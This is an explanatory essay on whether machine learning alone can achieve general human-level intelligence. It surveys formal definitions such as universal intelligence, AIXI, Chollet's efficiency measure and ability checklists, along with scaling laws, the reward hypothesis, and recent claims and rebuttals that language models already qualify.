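# Limits of machine learning as a route to general human-level intelligence

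## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Machine learning is a way of producing a computer program by fitting it to data or feedback instead of writing its rules by hand. Most current artificial intelligence (AI) is built this way. General human-level intelligence is the ability to handle the open-ended range of problems that people handle, about as well as people do. Cognitive scientists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether machine learning alone can capture that ability, partly because of the words in the question.

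*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a chess program with a person, which shows what "general" adds. The program works on a fixed problem, with one board, a limited number of pieces and a small set of rules, and it cannot do the dishes or diagnose an illness. A person can play the same game, wonder why the opponent has just left the room angry, and later use the scene in a novel. To do that, they draw on whatever they happen to know about pride or the opponent's bad week, and nobody could have listed in advance what would matter. Van Rooij and colleagues describe this as bringing arbitrary beliefs to bear on arbitrary new problems, and see it as the main reason human thought is so hard to explain or reproduce.

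Chess is a narrow task, meaning one with a bounded set of situations and a clear measure of success. Other tasks are harder to classify. A conversation to keep someone company can turn to any subject, even though the task seems much smaller than the whole of human thought.

Few people now argue that a program must be as narrow as the chess player. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow AI from "general-purpose" systems, which can summarise text, generate images and write computer code. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) credits today's language models with "a sweeping level of generality". But "general-purpose" is a weaker description than "human-level", because a system may attempt nearly every task and still do some badly, or do them well only when the request resembles something in its training.

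### How a program learns from examples

Chess also shows how the learning works. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, built a program that predicts which move a human player will make. Each training example pairs a position and the two players' ratings with the move the player chose. The examples came from fast games played on the website Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. The program is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength, or weight. The largest version has 79 million adjustable numbers. During training, the network guesses a move, and the training procedure compares the guess with the real move and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real move more likely next time. This process repeats across the games, without anyone writing rules for how people play.

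A network could do well on its training games by memorising them, so it has to be tested on games it has not seen. Researchers call doing well on unseen cases generalisation. Monroe and colleagues tested their networks on 884,049 positions from games played in 2022. Another research group had assembled the set, leaving out the first ten moves of every game, because openings are easy to memorise, and everything after a player's clock first fell below thirty seconds, because play under time pressure is erratic. The largest network picked the human's move 57.1% of the time. The previous best, 55.9%, came from a network more than four times the size that also searched ahead.

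The games in such a set come from a distribution, a rule that gives the probability of each possible example. Fast games on Lichess have a different distribution from slow games between professionals. Most Lichess games involve middling players, so Monroe and colleagues changed the distribution of their training games by resampling them to give every skill level equal weight. A test score describes performance on the distribution behind the test, so 57.1% on fast games is no direct evidence about slow ones. Bengio and colleagues use the term out-of-distribution failure for cases where a system breaks down on inputs, settings or tasks that it did not meet in training. Many doubts about machine learning concern such failures, since ordinary life keeps producing cases that no one has seen before.

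Any finite set of examples fits many explanations, so a learner also needs assumptions that favor some of them over others. These assumptions are its inductive bias. An earlier chess network treated the 64 squares as if they lay in a single line, which put opposite corners of the board as far apart as possible, although a bishop can cross from one to the other in one move. Monroe and colleagues instead added a component that adjusts the links between squares to the position on the board, and both playing strength and prediction improved. People therefore put some knowledge of chess into the design even though they wrote no rules of play, so "without writing rules by hand" is a matter of degree.

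A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. It learns much as a network learns to predict chess moves, with the text so far in place of the position and the next fragment in place of the move. In this stage, called pre-training, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model. Developers then train it further, often by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding a system for the results of its actions. According to Bengio and colleagues, the reward may depend on human preferences about the model's answers or on something checkable, such as whether a piece of code works or a sum is correct. Chess programs have long learned this way too. AlphaZero, from 2018, improved by playing against itself and learning from who won.

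### Formalising, and being like people

To formalise an ability can mean to state precisely what the ability is, or to produce an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure for a computer, that has it. Either can be done without the other. The rules of chess defined winning exactly long before Deep Blue became, in 1997, the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match. Conversely, a neural network can now predict human chess moves fairly well, though no one can state exactly what makes a move the one a person would play.

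Van Rooij and colleagues welcome formalising in the first sense and think the second out of reach. They grant, at least for argument's sake, that human thought is a form of computation, and so that some algorithm for it exists. They recommend precise statements of abilities such as perception and reasoning as proper work for cognitive science. What they deny is that anyone can feasibly obtain the algorithm by learning from human behaviour, and they offer a mathematical proof of this. Engineers tend to have the opposite temperament, content with a working system and no definition. That is a reasonable way to build things, but it makes proofs about them difficult, in either direction. Replying to van Rooij and colleagues, Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that nobody can prove a theorem about learning human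 behaviour without first giving a mathematical description of the distribution that human behaviour follows. ("AGI", for artificial general intelligence, is the field's usual name for a machine with general human-level ability.)

The word "human" is also ambiguous. A system is human-like if it makes the same responses as people, and human-level if it does as well as people. Monroe and colleagues used a single network design in two chess systems. Their move predictor is meant to be human-like. Given a weak player's rating, it should choose the move such a player would make, including natural mistakes. They also put the design into Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, and raised its strength by more than 100 points on the Elo scale, where weak players sit near 500 and the strongest humans near 3,000. Versions of the engine then beat Stockfish, the usual computer champion, in major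 tournaments. Engines of this kind are far stronger than any person and often play quite unlike one.

Van Rooij and colleagues write "human(-like or -level)" and mean their proof to cover both. But their formal condition measures how often a program's response is one that humans may give in the same situation, so a brilliant chess move that no person would play counts as a miss. General human-level intelligence concerns how well a system performs, so the proof needs a further argument to show that a learned program cannot perform as well as people.

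### Three readings of "machine learning alone"

On the strictest reading, "machine learning alone" means only predicting text. The purest example is a base model that has had only pre-training, so it has learned solely from what people have written, without rewards.

A wider reading covers any learning, including learning by trial and error. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, doubts that learning from human text is enough but has very few doubts about learning in general. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He objects that their weights never change while they are talking to people, and that the internet is finite while the world is "massively more complex" than any mind in it. But Silver and Sutton predict that agents learning mostly from their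 own experience will reach superhuman abilities.

The widest reading covers learned models joined to parts that people built by hand, as in Leela Chess Zero. Its network evaluates positions and suggests promising moves, and a hand-written search procedure uses that output to look ahead through possible continuations. Language models are now joined to similar parts. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Developers also write scaffolding, software that lets a model plan, keep notes or use a calculator. A proof checker, which mechanically verifies every step of a mathematical argument, can be another such part.

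The boundaries between these readings are blurry. If a proof checker supplies the reward during training and is then removed, the finished model is purely learned, although it learned from a hand-built checker. If the same checker stays attached and rejects bad proofs while the system is in use, the system is a hybrid. Monroe and colleagues point to chess networks that play at grandmaster strength without search, after training to imitate strong engines. If those engines used search, then search helped produce the networks' training data.

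Much of the argument about machine learning goes wrong because each side refutes a claim the other did not make. For example, a defender may cite an agent equipped with tools in reply to a criticism of text prediction, or a critic may treat the shortcomings of text prediction as a refutation of Sutton. Van Rooij and colleagues avoid this problem by making a very broad claim. The imaginary engineer in their proof may use any learning method, present or future. This breadth makes the claim interesting but also harder to prove.

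### Five claims a sceptic might be making

Sceptics differ among themselves too. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts their arguments by the kind of limit each one invokes. Put in terms of human-level ability, the five claims are these:

1. Human-level ability is not computable: no computer program of any kind could have it, however long it ran.
2. It is computable but intractable: a program could have it in principle, but the running time would grow too fast for any real machine.
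3. It is not learnable from feasible data: a practical program may exist, but a language model would need an impossible number of examples to arrive at it.
4. The network cannot represent it: no setting of the weights would produce the ability, whatever the training.
5. It is not a computation at all, and to expect it from a program is a category error.

In computer science, a problem is tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as the cube of the size, and intractable otherwise. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes the cube of the size needs a million steps, while one whose steps double with each unit of size needs about 10<sup>30</sup>. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe that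 all NP-hard problems are intractable, though nobody has proved it.

These terms can mislead readers of van Rooij and colleagues, who call human-like AI "intractable" but mean that *finding* the program by learning is intractable. They allow that the program itself, once found, might run quickly. Guerzhoy therefore classifies their argument as one about learnability, not intractability.

Guerzhoy puts many other arguments under learnability too, more than he expected. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, holds that human-level language needs an internal model of how the world works, and that language models lack one. Large enough networks can in principle represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so Guerzhoy takes the open question to be whether training on text would ever produce a world model. The category is large partly because he treats any claim that a model lacks some mechanism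 as a claim about learning unless there is reason to do otherwise. He is also a party to the dispute, since he wrote the reply to van Rooij and colleagues. The five claims are still worth separating because they differ in scope and in what would count against them.

Guerzhoy's scheme concerns language models, and he words all five of its claims in terms of producing language as well as people do. Three of them would apply far more widely. If human-level ability is uncomputable, intractable for any computer, or not a computation at all, the limit holds for every program, including those that learn by trial and error or use hand-built tools. The other two claims, about learnability and representation, apply only to language models as he words them. A critic has to argue separately that they extend to an agent that learns by acting or to a system with a search procedure attached.

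A system that learns an ability refutes the claim that the ability is unlearnable. Guerzhoy expects that if a human-level language system ever appears, it will do so before anyone has a formal proof that it is truly human-level. But no such demonstration would persuade a critic who holds that thought is not computation, since that critic can accept every test result and still deny that the program thinks.

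## Mathematical definitions of general intelligence

Some researchers have tried to define general intelligence mathematically for any agent, human or not. Others define it by listing what an educated adult can do. Both groups have to decide which problems count and how much weight to give each one, and most of the disputes are about these choices.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn each part of that phrase into mathematics. In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action. In one of their examples the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will come up heads, then sees the coins and earns a reward if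 the guess was right. They think that seemingly any game, puzzle or test fits this pattern. An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> · V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π, the agent, is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ, an environment, is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward.
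- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, the reference machine.

The Σ adds up the results for every environment in E, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity K because a short program can print it, while a random string of the same length almost certainly has no short program.

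The environments cannot all count equally, because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter weight them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the facts. For example, nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight to reward agents that expect simple patterns. Each extra bit in the shortest program that computes an environment halves its weight, since a bit has two possible values. A complex environment can still be easy, for example if it has a rich structure but gives full reward whatever the agent does.

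Suppose only three environments existed. In the first, one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, the agent gets a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The third is chess. The code lengths and rewards in this table are invented, and real programs would be much longer.

| Agent | Button game (3 bits, weight 1/8) | Switching game (5 bits, weight 1/32) | Chess (10 bits, weight 1/1024) | Score |
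|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Simple learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.128 |
| Flexible learner | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.141 |

The simple learner only records which action has brought the most reward, so it never learns the switching game. The flexible learner can, because it also takes its own last move into account. The specialist scores almost nothing for playing perfect chess, which is also why Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below even a crude learning agent.

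Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, uses the same weights to predict the next digit of a sequence. It takes every program whose output begins with the digits seen so far, weights each one by its length, and predicts the digit with the greatest total weight. If some program generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions stays below a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, extends the method from predicting to acting. It weights every environment that fits its history, calculates the average future reward of each possible action across those environments, and takes the action with the highest average. AIXI gets the highest possible Υ almost by definition, because Υ is an agent's expected reward under the same weighted mixture of environments.

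### Two objections

No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly. To find K for every string, a program would have to determine which shorter programs eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in general. Legg and Hutter accept this but reply that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity of any kind, even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they had defined it by a fixed list of checks, somebody could build an obviously regular sequence that passed them all.

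A practical test could sample environments and weight each by the length of its program, or replace K with a measure that also counts running time. Legg and Veness (2011) attempted this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, though they say that turning the definition into a test is not straightforward. I.Q.-style sequence puzzles based on the running-time measure already existed and had given sensible results with people. So this objection limits how exactly anyone can measure universal intelligence, a problem many useful definitions share.

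The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. Suppose the machine in the example had the rules of chess built in, so that chess took only 2 bits to describe. Every other program might then need a 9-bit prefix to make the machine behave like the ordinary one, which would put the button game at 12 bits and the switching game at 14. The chess specialist would then move from last to first, scoring 0.25 against 0.075 for the flexible learner and about 0.0003 for the simple learner. No code length changed by more than 9 bits, but a 9-bit change alters a weight by a factor of 512.

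Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can drastically change both how AIXI behaves and how agents score. For any behaviour that a program could produce, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that acts normally while the agent sticks to that behaviour and gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. Some reference machines give this environment about half of all the weight. An AIXI that uses such a machine will stick to the behaviour unless it expects almost no reward from doing so, and an agent that does nothing scores very close to the maximum. An AIXI built on one machine can also score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter, who invented AIXI, conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

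Changing the universal Turing machine affects Solomonoff induction much less than AIXI, because it adds only a constant number of prediction mistakes. A predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed, so it can correct its errors. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If AIXI avoids an action because it wrongly expects a severe penalty, it never gets the evidence that would correct that expectation.

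One reply is to exclude unnatural machines. Legg and Hutter noted in 2007 that the ranking of agents could shift with the choice of machine, but expected the effect to be small for very capable agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory test of naturalness. Requiring that the machine be easy to translate into an agreed one still leaves the agreed one to be chosen, and it offers little protection. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine rigged to reward doing nothing, with a margin of one in a thousand, needs only 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine. Universal intelligence therefore gives an exact definition only after someone has chosen a machine, and that choice determines which environments matter.

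### Intelligence as efficiency in gaining skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale and compares intelligence to physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb mountains but would be helpless on Venus, so fitness is general only within a human range. He thinks human thought is similarly limited. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence needs a stated scope of tasks, and that the tasks of human life are the only scope researchers can meaningfully use at present.

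He also thinks that tests of skill measure the wrong thing, because a developer can buy skill. One way is to build in knowledge of the task, as the makers of Deep Blue did, and another is to supply unlimited training data. Even a program that just stores past situations and looks up the nearest match could master a video game, given enough recorded play, and it would be useless at everything else. So Chollet measures how efficiently a system turns what it starts with and what it meets into new skill. Leaving out some averaging, each task contributes

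value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all tasks in the scope. "Value" is how much the evaluator cares about the task. The last three quantities are shares of the information in the shortest program that solves it. Priors are the share that the system had before training. Experience is the relevant new information that it received during training, and a slow learner that needs the same hint repeatedly pays for it each time. Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing after combining the starting system with the simplest program that fits the training cases. If two systems with priors of 0.1 reach the same skill on a task of difficulty 0.6, one with experience of 0.4 and the other with 2.9, the first gets a factor of 1.2 and the second 0.2.

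Chollet illustrates the difficulty term with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and the shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". That rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. Chollet therefore denies that intelligence is finding the simplest fit to past data.

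Legg and Hutter had argued against including efficiency in the definition. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it cleverer than the person just because its brain was smaller. Their example concerns computing resources, whereas Chollet's formula concerns information, and they note that their own measure already rewards agents that learn quickly from data. But a similar doubt applies to Chollet's formula. A program might need far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime to reach human-level ability at everything people do, and the formula would still give it a low score. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, expresses doubt that the ordinary notion of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency.

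Chollet presents his definition as useful rather than as the one true definition. It also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly. The evaluator chooses the tasks and their values. To make the definition practical, he built ARC, a set of grid puzzles that neither the system being tested nor its developers should have seen before.

### Definitions by human abilities

A third approach defines general intelligence by comparison with people rather than through the theory of computation. In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed its Levels of AGI, which grade a system by its performance and its generality. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), a "competent" general system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms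 everyone. The tasks are non-physical and include learning new skills. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, counts as a narrow virtuoso system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme treats systems as either narrow or general, and propose five grades of generality.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, are more specific. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from about a century of intelligence testing. The list has ten parts:

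- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them
- vision
- hearing
- speed

"A Definition of AGI" (2025) scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points. Those points are divided among narrower abilities; knowledge of history, for instance, is worth 2. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

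The total is easy to misread, since a score of 57% does not mean that a system is 57% of the way to general intelligence. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system could earn 9 points for speed while being unable to retain anything new, and asks whether such a system is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) likewise objects that an average can hide the complete absence of one ability behind strength in another. These criticisms apply more to scores below 100% than to the definition itself, because a system that scores 100% has every ability.

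Legg and Hutter, and also Chollet, had raised a deeper worry about giving human tests to machines. Such tests assume a human test-taker, whose success on a few puzzles suggests wider ability, but a program might consist of tricks for exactly those puzzles. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to the Levels, tries to address this with outside auditors and private tasks that the system has never seen. It replaces the single score with a profile of ten faculties, showing what share of people the system beats on each. Shane Legg, who had earlier wanted a measure not tied to any species, is a co-author of this human-based one. The paper acknowledges that good tests are scarce for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking).

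These schemes compare systems with different groups of people. The Levels use skilled adults, Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, and Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. The same system could therefore be human-level under one scheme and fall short under another.

### Is generality always relative to a set of tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "AGI" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. Under this definition, a system must meet nine conditions relative to those choices, such as succeeding on nearly all tasks drawn from the distribution, adapting quickly to new tasks and coping with small changes.

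Majumdar's main theorem is that the same agent can count as AGI under one distribution of tasks but not under another. The proof uses two distributions, one containing only a task the agent does well and the other containing only a task it does badly. If the pass mark is set between the agent's performance on the two tasks, the agent passes under the first distribution and fails under the second.

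This argument is weak support for such a large conclusion. A distribution with a single task in it is about as far from general as possible, and Majumdar included the breadth condition to exclude competence in a single domain. Doing well on that task also leaves some of the other conditions unproved, such as the requirement that practice on earlier tasks improve performance on later ones. Breadth can also be defined without reference to a particular distribution, because an agent that passes every task in the family will succeed on nearly all tasks under every distribution over it. Majumdar objects that adding one impossible task to the family would make every agent fail this standard. That is a good reason not to use the standard, which people would also fail, but it doesn't make the standard meaningless. A claim of generality still needs a stated range of tasks, as Chollet had said, and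 Majumdar allows that a stated class of distributions would do.

Majumdar presents another theorem to show that an "arbitrarily small" change of distribution can destroy AGI status. The proof needs a change larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. If an agent may fail 5% of tasks and fails 1%, more than 4 percentage points of probability must move onto tasks it fails before it loses the status. Only an agent already at the limit could lose it through an arbitrarily small change. Majumdar also argues, from an extension of Turing's result, that no program can correctly certify every possible agent, but engineers can still test a particular one.

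### What a definition gives a builder

All of these definitions formalise general intelligence in the first sense, by stating what the ability is. Only Legg and Hutter's comes with a procedure for achieving it, AIXI, which no computer can run. Burnell and colleagues deliberately describe what a system can accomplish and leave open how it does so. They also test the whole system, including any built-in tools, and concede that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. Passing their tests would therefore not show whether learning alone had produced the ability.

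Chollet suggests that developers could use a computable approximation of his formula more directly, as the quantity to optimise. They would still need a method for optimising it, and enough unfamiliar tasks that the system could not prepare for the test in advance. The ability lists are more useful for finding faults. Developers can see from GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories that it lacks this ability, but they still have to find out whether more training would supply it or whether they need a different design.

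## The case that learning is enough

People who think learning is enough expect more or better training to fill gaps such as GPT-5's missing long-term memory. Their most basic argument is about human beings.

### The argument from evolution and brains

As far as anyone can tell, physical processes produced human intelligence. Natural selection shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, without anyone writing rules for thought, and a child then learns to talk, and perhaps to do algebra, within a couple of decades. So at least one process of trial and feedback leads to human-level ability. David Chalmers (2010) adds in *The Singularity* that engineers should manage it faster because, unlike evolution, they have foresight. Turing had used the same comparison in 1950 to propose writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it. The program's starting structure would take the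 place of heredity, and the experimenter's choices would take the place of natural selection.

The example of evolution and brains is a good reply to anyone who holds that no process of this kind could produce human-level intelligence. The reply assumes that a computer can copy what evolution and brains do closely enough to get the same ability, which critics who think that thought is not computation will reject. Van Rooij and colleagues grant this assumption, but their proof is about learning from examples of human behaviour, which is not how evolution worked.

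The argument is much weaker on the computation and time required. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) estimates that rerunning evolution within a year would take a computer capable of between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second, supposing 10<sup>25</sup> neurons had to be simulated for a billion years. Even the lower figure comes to more than 10<sup>38</sup> operations in all. Engineers could presumably skip much of this, because a lot of evolution's selection was for things other than intelligence, such as resistance to disease, but nobody knows how much. Evolution's success on Earth also doesn't show that success was likely, because even if intelligent life arose on only one planet in a trillion trillion, any intelligent observers would find themselves on that planet.

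It also leaves open how much of the ability is inborn. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fit in under 800 megabytes, while an adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections. The genome is therefore too small to specify each connection, which leaves much of the wiring to experience. But a small genome can still encode a strong inductive bias. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (Carvalho and Lampinen, 2025) compares two kinds of experiment on mice. In a standard two-choice laboratory test, mice typically need 10,000 trials over three to six weeks to reach about 67% accuracy. Mice that were free to explore a labyrinth with 63 T-junctions found an efficient path after about ten rewards. Carvalho and Lampinen use the contrast to argue for more natural experiments. It also suggests that mice inherit some of what they need to navigate a labyrinth, since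 their ancestors lived in burrows and did not face two-choice tests.

The argument from evolution supports the reading of "machine learning alone" that allows any kind of learning. It gives little support to the strictest of the three readings, because neither natural selection nor childhood consists of predicting text.

### What a large network can represent

The universal approximation theorems partly address the worry that, even if some learning process works, neural networks might be the wrong kind of system for it. In 1989 George Cybenko proved the best-known version. For any continuous function of a fixed number of inputs over a bounded range, there is a network with a single layer of units between input and output that approximates the function to within any chosen margin of error across the whole range.

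A neural network can approximate a curve, such as y = x² between 0 and 1, with a series of bars like those in a bar chart. A unit with a very large weight behaves like a switch that turns on when the input passes a certain point. Adding a second switch that cancels the first a little later makes a bar, which can be any height. Ten bars side by side can stay within 0.1 of the curve everywhere, and a hundred within 0.01. The same holds for more complicated functions, such as one that takes a passage of text, coded as numbers, and gives a probability for each possible next fragment. So if there is no limit on a network's size, it is hard to argue that no network could represent human-level ability.

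But with ten bars along each of 20 inputs, the bar-chart method needs 10<sup>20</sup> bars. A lookup table with fine enough entries offers the same guarantee, and few people consider lookup tables a route to intelligence.

Representing a function is also different from learning it. If every training example for the curve had an x below 0.5, the bars above 0.5 could have any height and the network would still fit every example. The theorem guarantees that good weights exist but doesn't show how to find them from the available examples. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that fitting weights to a set of examples is NP-hard even for a network of three units. Defenders reply that this is a worst case, and that ordinary training of very large networks usually finds good weights, for reasons theorists only partly understand. Their evidence is experience with real networks, which research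 on scaling has documented most systematically.

### Scaling laws

Researchers measure how well a language model predicts text by its loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment of text that came next. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 10% has a loss of 2.30. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the loss is proportional to the amount of computation, data or weights raised to a small negative power, a relationship called a power law. For computation the power was about −0.05, so using ten times as much cut the loss by about 11%.

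Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula that covers weights and data together:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 / D<sup>0.28</sup>

N is the number of weights and D is the number of text fragments used in training. The 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. The table applies the formula with 20 fragments per weight, close to the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. The last column converts the loss into a typical probability for the right fragment.

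| Weights | Text fragments | Operations | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 10<sup>20</sup> | 2.58 | 7.6% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2.13 | 11.8% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.91 | 14.8% |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.80 | 16.5% |

Each row takes a hundred times as much computation as the one above it, and each improvement is about half the previous one. Enthusiasts point out that the trend is regular enough for a laboratory to forecast from small runs how well an enormous one will predict, and that the curve shows no point where improvement suddenly stops. Sceptics point to the shrinking gains, and to the fact that the formula covers only the prediction of text drawn from the same distribution as the training text. It does not show whether a fall from 1.91 to 1.80 would give a model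 a new ability, such as planning a journey.

Some evidence connects scale to ability. In *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, on his blog infinitefaculty, Andrew Lampinen describes an experiment by Raventós and Paul in which a network had to work out the linear rule connecting some numbers. After training on only a few different rules, the network treated each new puzzle as a mixture of rules it had memorised. Once the training rules were varied enough, it switched to something close to the correct general method, which also worked for rules not seen in training. Lampinen thinks this kind of change explains why engineers now find it easier to build a broadly capable system and then specialise it than to build a narrow one from scratch. However, the new rules came from the same distribution as the old ones, so the experiment doesn't test how a learner handles a new kind of problem.

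### The Bitter Lesson and the reward hypothesis

Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) advises researchers to favor simple methods that can use more computing power. He argues that over seventy years, researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first but later held them back, and that such methods then overtook them. He gives chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples.

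Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" names two methods that keep improving with more computation, learning and search, though it is often quoted as an argument for learning. Deep Blue, for example, won at chess by searching enormous numbers of positions. The history Sutton describes therefore supports combining learning with search at least as well as it supports learning alone. His examples also come from tasks with a clear measure of success. A little built-in knowledge can still help, as when Monroe and colleagues improved their chess networks by adapting them to the shape of the board.

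In *Reward Is Enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) conjecture that a sufficiently powerful reinforcement learner could reach general intelligence by maximising one simple reward in a rich enough world. They imagine a squirrel that is rewarded only for satisfying its hunger. To do well, it has to recognise nuts, control its body, remember where it buried its store and deal with other squirrels. On this view, nobody needs to design perception, memory and social skill separately, because the learner must develop them all to earn its reward.

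The argument is weakest where it moves from needing an ability to acquiring it. Natural selection has rewarded bacteria for surviving for over three billion years, and they have become very good at it without developing abstract reasoning. The reply is that the environment must reward intelligence and the learner must be capable of it, but then the argument depends mostly on those conditions. Silver and colleagues concede that they offer no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need.

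Sutton can hold this view and still criticize language models, as he did in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He objected that they learn to imitate what people would say rather than to predict what will happen, and that they have no real goal, since their next word does not have to achieve anything in the world. He suggested that they might become another example of the bitter lesson, because they depend on human knowledge and may be overtaken by systems that learn from experience. These objections fit base models best. Developers now also reward models for working code and correct sums, which gives them something to achieve during training, but this does not address his further objection that their weights stay fixed in use.

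### The claim that it has already happened

In early 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego, who argue that current language models already have general intelligence. According to the university's account, by Erika Johnson, they define it as breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with strong performance in each. They don't require perfection or mastery of everything, since no individual meets these standards.

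Chen and colleagues sort their evidence into three tiers and think that models have met the first two. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation, where another group at the university had found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. They answer the complaint that models invent facts by pointing to people's false memories, and the complaint that models lack bodies by pointing to Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

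The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, replies that the definition is circular. Chen and colleagues begin from a system that can do almost all the *cognitive* tasks a person can, and "cognitive" usually means "requiring intelligence". He also considers the definition too broad, because it would count a perfect imitation of intelligence as the real thing, just as defining gold as a yellow metal would include pyrite. He holds that intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, joining them into propositions and reasoning from one to another. He argues that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, so better programs only make the imitation more convincing.

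The alleged circularity is easy to fix by listing the tasks, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. The comparison with conjuring is also limited, because a program that only seems to understand number theory may still produce a valid proof, whereas a magician who seems to saw an assistant in half hasn't done so. Feser's objection is about whether the machine really thinks, so it doesn't count against general human-level intelligence in the sense of performance.

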